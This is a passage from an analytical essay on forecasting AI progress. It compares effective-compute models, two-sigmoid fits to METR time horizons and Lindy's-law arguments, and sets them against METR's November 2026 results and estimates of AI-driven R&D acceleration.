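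All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is some evidence that the dates don't result from a flaw peculiar to time horizons. It is much weaker evidence against a temporary speed-up, because each method extends a growth rate estimated during the years of rapid RL scaling. The uplift estimate does include one correction for above-trend progress. Surveys of Anthropic staff implied that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 2 months, but the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Adjusting for that lengthened the estimated doubling time to about 3.5 months.

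The August update also fixed an error that resembles the RL problem. The model had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress, when it was starting to help noticeably. Effective compute was therefore growing faster than the model assumed, so the model overestimated how much each order of magnitude lengthened horizons. Applying that overestimate to future growth made the forecast too early. Leaving out a burst of effective compute from RL would have the same effect. If horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.65 orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude corresponds to 1.8 doublings. Counting only 1.03 orders of magnitude would raise that estimate to 2.9.

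Lifland and colleagues also changed the website to display ECI by default instead of effective compute, partly because training compute as "a single scalar that determines capability seems increasingly fraught". In the model, ECI is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. It is 161 today and rises 15 points a year, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. ECI is easier to compare with published scores, but the model still uses a single curve. The AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by late November 2026.

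### Old-paradigm and new-paradigm units

A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought essay by Davidson and Houlden, raised a more basic difficulty. The essay mentions a possible paradigm shift that brings massive progress without a large increase in effective compute. The reader thought this was a contradiction, since any gain in ability counts by definition as more effective compute, and wondered whether the essay meant that no amount of compute would be enough in the old paradigm.

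The reply described a hypothetical new paradigm in which each doubling of compute raises ability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. The shift might bring more than ten years of progress at the 2020–2025 rate, or more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute by the old measure. By the new paradigm's measure, the same gain might be only a couple of orders of magnitude.

Since 1,000 is about 2^10, each order of magnitude of compute in the new paradigm is worth ten in the old one. In the two-slope formula, the new slope is ten times the old, so a k-fold increase in new-paradigm compute is equivalent to a k^10-fold increase in old-paradigm compute. The same gain can be correctly described as one order of magnitude or ten, depending on which paradigm's compute is the unit, just as the Transformer's advantage depends on whether it is compared with an LSTM or with a plain Transformer.

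RL is a real case with the slopes the other way round. On Ord's numbers, an order of magnitude of RL compute buys less than an order of pretraining compute, but developers could climb six of them cheaply. The size of the scale-up depends on what a forecaster counts:

| What the forecaster counts | Size of the RL scale-up |
|---|---|
| RL compute | 1,000,000x |
| Pretraining compute for the same gain | 100x |
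| Total training cost | at most 2x |

If pretraining alone would level off below the RL model's score on a test, the middle figure has no finite value. Redwood Research says effective compute also leaves out paradigm shifts, improvements that help more at larger scale, and gains confined to fields such as competition maths.

Forecasters can still use effective compute to rank past models and estimate roughly how far they have come. But they can't tell from the growth rate of a number that mixes several units what the next increment will require, because that depends on which curve the increment comes from. The unit can also change unannounced, because the AI Futures Model defines effective compute by the present-day training process, which had a different mix of pretraining and RL in December 2025 than in August 2026. A gap of four orders of magnitude to the Automated Coder therefore need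 not mean the same thing at both dates.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* combines two measures of effective compute in one estimate. It estimates that each order of magnitude moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals. Some of the evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ by about 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of general effective compute and about one standard deviation on exams. Other evidence comes from o1-preview, o1 and o3, each about one standard deviation better than the last in competitive programming and maths. For these models, the essay measures effective compute applied to RL on programming and maths problems. Combining the two measures treats a tenfold increase in RL as equal to a tenfold increase in general effective compute, whereas Ord's exchange rate would make it worth a third as much.

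The same essay suggests measuring future gains in years of progress at the recent rate instead. This avoids choosing a paradigm, but the amount of progress in a year depends on the period used to set the rate. The frontier advanced about 8 ECI points a year before 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so "five years of progress" could mean about 40 points or about 75.

### What a two-curve model would need

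The smallest change would be to replace the single product of training compute and software efficiency with two terms:

ability = a·log10(S_P × P) + b·log10(S_R × R) + constant

P and R are pretraining and RL compute, and S_P and S_R are the efficiencies of the methods used for each. Ability has to be measured on an outside scale, such as ECI, and not in effective compute, because the point is to avoid converting one kind of compute into the other. A working version would also need:

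- **A budget.** P and R have to add up to the training budget. This constraint alone would produce the bend that the doubling-time parameter can't.
- **A changing slope.** In the chess experiment, b rose with the amount of pretraining, and in longer RL runs the gains flatten towards a ceiling. A constant b would miss both effects.
- **Tasks.** The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland lengthens his own forecast partly because they may not. RL compute without new tasks is worth less, so the supply of tasks needs its own growth rate.
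- **New curves.** Kokotajlo suggested treating new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope changes. Without something like this, a two-curve model predicts a slowdown whenever its second curve runs out and can never predict a third.

The last item is a serious argument for keeping the simpler model. Redwood Research noted that time horizons grew surprisingly smoothly even as the sources of progress changed, perhaps because successive approaches average out. Readers of the December post similarly pointed to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily for decades while the underlying technology kept changing. If a new method always arrives as the last one becomes expensive, a straight line fitted to the whole series will forecast better than a detailed model of two curves, one of which has little growth left.

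That argument is much stronger for a trend measured over decades than for a speed measured since 2024. A forecaster could accept it and still use the slower long-run rate, which already includes the gaps between methods.

A two-curve model also has more parameters to estimate, and a METR researcher's first complaint about the existing model was that it had too many. Public data aren't enough to estimate a, b, S_P and S_R separately, because most companies don't publish how they divide their training compute. If a company released two models with the same pretraining and RL methods but different amounts of RL compute, and published those amounts, researchers could estimate b directly at the relevant scale.

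## The two-sigmoid forecast of AI time horizons and what followed

One published model gives pretraining and reasoning separate curves, but plots them against date rather than compute. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) treated reasoning training as a second S-curve that multiplies the base model's ability. Using METR's time horizons, they concluded in February 2026 that progress could level off within months without another breakthrough. Later models went well past the levels those curves allowed. That doesn't establish that returns to RL compute have held up, because pretraining, inference and AI-assisted research also changed in 2026.

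### A second S-curve for reasoning

METR's original trend is a straight line through the logarithm of time horizon, plotted against release date. It implies a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge and colleagues reused METR's results for 15 models, each the best available when it came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They began with a single S-curve:

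h = γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and d is the release date. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling, while δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and timing. At the inflection point the curve is halfway to its ceiling, and after that each month adds less than the one before. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

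Their main model splits ability in two:

h = γ1·b(d)·(1 + γ2·r(d))

Base ability b and reasoning ability r each follow a sigmoid in release date, with its own steepness and timing. The reasoning term applies only to models that have had reasoning training and are using it. If γ1 is 1 hour, γ2 is 5 and base ability has reached 0.8, a model without reasoning has a horizon of 48 minutes. With reasoning ability at 0.5, the horizon is 0.8 × (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 2.8 hours. As both abilities approach 1, the horizon levels off at 6 hours.

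Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning needs a strong base model. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, better-pretrained models gained more from the same RL, which supports this premise.

The fit placed the inflection of base ability on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the inflection of reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. In this model, bigger models and more data drove progress until about 2024, and reasoning sustained it as base ability levelled off. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Reasoning ability is at half its final value at its inflection, so with base ability near its ceiling, the horizon can at most roughly double after that point, however large γ2 is.

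### The errors of the rival fits

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and METR's estimates. The last column of the table shows the square root of this number, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 |
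| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The S-curves have smaller errors, but these errors can't rank the shapes because the models were fitted to different objectives. METR's regression minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, the single S-curve fit minimises error in minutes, and the split models maximise the likelihood of the individual task results. The model with two exponentials reduces to METR's plain exponential when γ2 is close to zero. If it had been fitted to minimise error in minutes, it could not have done worse than METR's line, yet its error is more than eight times larger. The model with two S-curves likewise includes the single S-curve as a special case but has a larger error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different objectives make the comparison unfair.

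Measuring error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to recent models. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Missing it by 10% adds about 188 to the sum of squared errors, while giving GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of the measured few seconds adds less than 1. The single S-curve therefore mostly describes the models released since o1-preview, whose horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month.

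### Why a run of S-curves can look exponential

Well below its inflection point, a sigmoid is almost exactly exponential, because σ(x) is close to e^x when x is very negative. Multiplying several sigmoids adds their logarithms, so their slopes on a logarithmic plot also add up. Ge and colleagues prove what happens with k identical sigmoids whose inflection points lie a distance α apart. Before the first inflection, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first and the last, it follows roughly

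f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

and after the last it is nearly flat.

Suppose three sigmoids are multiplied together, and each would double every 12 months on its own in its early phase. While all three are rising, their product doubles every 4 months. The product doubles every 6 months once one sigmoid has levelled off, and every 12 months once two have. A forecaster with a year or two of data between two inflections would see a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot. Only a longer series would show that the slope keeps falling.

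The theorem explains why growth can continue after one technology's gains level off. It can't explain why METR's time horizons began growing faster, because every inflection in it lowers the growth rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The fitted model allows for this through the 1 in its reasoning term. The factor 1 + γ2·r stays close to 1 while r is tiny, rises once γ2·r is comparable to 1, and levels off at 1 + γ2 as r approaches 1. On a logarithmic plot it looks like a single smooth step. A technology that arrives late can therefore speed up the total's growth for a while before its own contribution levels off.

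A series of such steps can look exponential as long as new ones keep coming. If each new method eventually makes time horizons 64 times longer (six doublings) and a new method appears every two years, horizons double every four months on average. If one appears every four years, they double every eight months. In this picture of stacked S-curves, the gains from each method level off, so the long-run growth rate depends on how often new methods appear and how much each one adds.

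Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They acknowledge that their own model has to end in a plateau, because it has no term for a third curve. The data could affect only when the plateau came and how high it was.

### What 15 models can't settle

METR rejects S-curves for its data because it sees no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the early, rising part of an S-curve, small differences in them lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. The table shows three made-up curves that start at 15 minutes and at first double about every four months.

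| Month | Exponential | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 10-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 14 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 36 | 128 hours | 56 hours | 9.3 hours |

After a year, the lowest curve is only 15% below the highest, well within the uncertainty of a typical time-horizon estimate. Two years later, they differ by a factor of 14. The reasoning curve in Ge and colleagues' model is similarly hard to determine from the data, because its inflection falls more than six months after the last model included. Ge and colleagues report a single date for each inflection, with no margin of error.

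The two parts of the two-sigmoid model are also hard to estimate separately. The last AI model on the list without reasoning training, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out a month before the estimated inflection of base ability. Every later model on the list has had reasoning training, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets users switch its reasoning off. The later data therefore show little more than the product of the two curves. Continued improvement in base ability, combined with slower gains from reasoning, might fit about as well.

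Base ability may well have kept improving. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can handle without writing out their reasoning. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 have 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes, and that length has doubled about once a year since 2019. This is an imperfect measure of base ability, because RL can also improve answers given without written steps, and short questions differ from long software projects. OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss fit a plateau better up to GPT-5.2, but the loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, which is inconsistent with a sigmoid that has levelled off.

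Some of the steep climb after 2024 may also come from measuring AI progress in human task time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was about 10 minutes, so the early reasoning models crossed much of this easy stretch just as the reasoning curve began to rise.

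Plotting ability against the date causes a different problem, because the curve also bends when RL spending can no longer grow faster than the training budget, even if returns to RL compute hold up. A model whose only input is the date would represent this bend as reasoning ability approaching its ceiling.

### The models that came next

Before the preprint came out, METR had already measured a time horizon near the single S-curve's ceiling. The fitted curve reached its inflection, at half its ceiling, two months before GPT-5 appeared. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above 274 minutes, or 4.6 hours. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among Ge and colleagues' 15 models and had a horizon of about five hours.

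Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February 2026, 16 days after the date on the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is above the single S-curve's ceiling.

The forecast with two S-curves allowed more growth. If horizons doubled every seven months starting from GPT-5, they would reach about 6.7 hours by July 2026, when the forecast diverges from METR's exponential. If they could at most double after that, the ceiling would be around 13 hours. Opus 4.6 was close to that ceiling five months before July 2026, but the interval around its estimate is too wide to rule out the forecast.

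People who extrapolated the exponential also made forecasts that were too low. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would be under about 15. By March she considered this much too conservative. She also warned that the test was nearly saturated, with few very long tasks, and that the estimates of how long those took humans were often guesses. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test could therefore no longer reliably measure the longest horizons a month before the date the two-curve model gave for its bend.

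### Stacked S-curves and Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the forecast in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but says this doesn't tell anyone when. His examples include solar power forecasts that predicted year after year that growth was about to level off, and United Nations projections that made the same mistake about falling birth rates. He puts the Wharton team's plateau first in the list because the next model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

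Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example of stacked S-curves. Three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, each improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. The sequence ended at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

He says forecasters who understand what drives a trend should model it. For those who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI scaling began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the rule gives it about seven more. Under the usual mathematical form of the rule, a trend of age t ends within the next s years with probability s/(t + s), which for two years is 2/9, or 22%.

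The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. The general rise in ability goes back at least to 2019, but the faster pace dates from 2024. Counting from o1-preview, the fast trend was 20 months old in May 2026, and the same formula gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's law therefore reasonably supports continued progress, but only weakly supports progress at the speed of the RL era.

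Alexander disagrees with Ge and colleagues less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both sides think a long exponential can consist of S-curves, and Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible. They disagree over whether to assume that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field, but they assume in their published curve that it won't.

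### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI described the same change in April 2026 without assuming a ceiling. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated the test with later dates. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best for the combined benchmark index (ECI), the logarithm of time horizon and a mathematics index. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other.

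If reasoning training were a constant compute multiplier, it would cause the jump but not change the slope. A new quantity to scale would produce the steeper line, as long as developers kept increasing it. However, the line may be steeper per year only because RL compute was growing very fast. Epoch AI also points out that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

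This is much stronger evidence than Ge and colleagues' in-sample errors because the predictions were tested on later data. But several curves that accelerate steadily, with no separate line for reasoning models, predicted about as well on any one measure, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. None of the eight candidate curves has a ceiling, so the test could detect an acceleration but couldn't compare that with an approaching plateau.

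The later growth in RL didn't bring further jumps of that size. Greenblatt had thought a big scale-up of RL might raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that, though progress over the year was still faster than before.

### The February forecast of a slowdown

A forecast posted online in February 2026 treated the faster trend as real but temporary. METR (2026) had just released a larger set of tasks, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Using the newest models, the forecaster estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months.

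The forecaster expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL would take up a sizable share of compute spending and developers could no longer increase it cheaply. In the main scenario, the slowdown begins in 2026 and the doubling time returns to seven months by 2027. After two years at the faster pace, horizons would still be about ten times longer than under the old trend, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old rate. Developers would have made that gain with almost no extra growth in compute costs.

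This forecast predicts slower growth without assuming a ceiling, whereas Ge and colleagues predict an end to growth. It ties the date of the slowdown to an observable cause, RL's share of compute. The forecaster also recognized that the forecast could be wrong if AI tools became good enough to speed up research inside the companies.

### METR's November 2026 results

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, which implies a doubling about every 4.2 months over those 20 months, though the tasks changed in between.

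The table compares these results with the forecasts. The hours in the first three rows are rough because they come from extending each curve from GPT-5's horizon.

| Forecast | What it implied for late 2026 | Compared with METR's results |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | No more than about 5 hours | Too low by a factor of 5 or more |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | Flattening below about 13 hours | Too low, and the trend was still rising |
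| METR's original trend | About 10 hours | Too low by a factor of 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models | Continued growth at the faster pace | Consistent |
| February slowdown forecast | Doubling time starting to lengthen from 3.5 months | No slowdown visible yet |

The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the horizons in hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that allowing for uncertainty in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the times for the new tasks were overestimated by that much, the 27-hour horizon would really be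 about 12 hours, just under the ceiling of the two-sigmoid model. The continued doubling is therefore the stronger evidence against that forecast. The formula could still fit with a later inflection for reasoning, but that would confirm how little the original data constrained it.

November was too early to judge the slowdown forecast. If the doubling time rose from 3.5 months to 7 in the middle of 2026, horizons six months later would be about 1.8 times shorter than on the fast trend. That gap is smaller than the one between Opus 4.6's central estimate and the bottom of its interval. After a year the gap would be 3.3-fold and much easier to see. The forecast also allows for a slowdown that doesn't start until 2027.

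### Progress on tasks without checkable answers

The trend covers the kind of task that suits RL best. Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that requires judgment, where the models did much worse. In one task, METR's staff scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did make some progress on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are still too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

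A likely reason is that RL works best with a clear, quick signal of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task that lacks such a signal. The result fits Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on WeirdML.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) goes further and argues that METR's trend is badly misleading about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks, he estimated the horizon at an 80% success rate to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

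The data cover only four months at one company, and real work includes tasks that no model could complete with the information it has. Still, Naam's figures would be consistent with a version of the slowdown in which RL keeps lengthening time horizons on checkable tasks while performance on other work improves more slowly.

### Other causes of the steady trend

Even on checkable tasks, a steady doubling time doesn't show that each tenfold increase in RL compute still adds as much as before. OpenAI's faster gains from pretraining would also lengthen horizons, and more inference compute can too. METR checks that each model has enough tokens to finish its tasks, so a model that makes good use of a longer chain of thought gets a longer horizon without extra training.

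AI now does a growing share of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this at any company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these figures.

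In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which replaced the AI Futures Project's August forecasts on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI alone. The figure follows if the 80% applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The remaining causes, including any change in RL, would then account for a factor of only 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

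A speed-up of this size could hide a large slowdown in RL. By Ord's numbers, effective compute would grow by about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, down from 1.65, once RL compute grew no faster than the budget. If AI made all progress 1.7 times faster, the rate would rise to 1.75, slightly more than before the slowdown, and time horizons would keep doubling about every four months. This is only an illustration, because METR's figure describes one company in one month. Time horizons would also double at that pace if RL had not slowed and AI had contributed much less than METR guessed.
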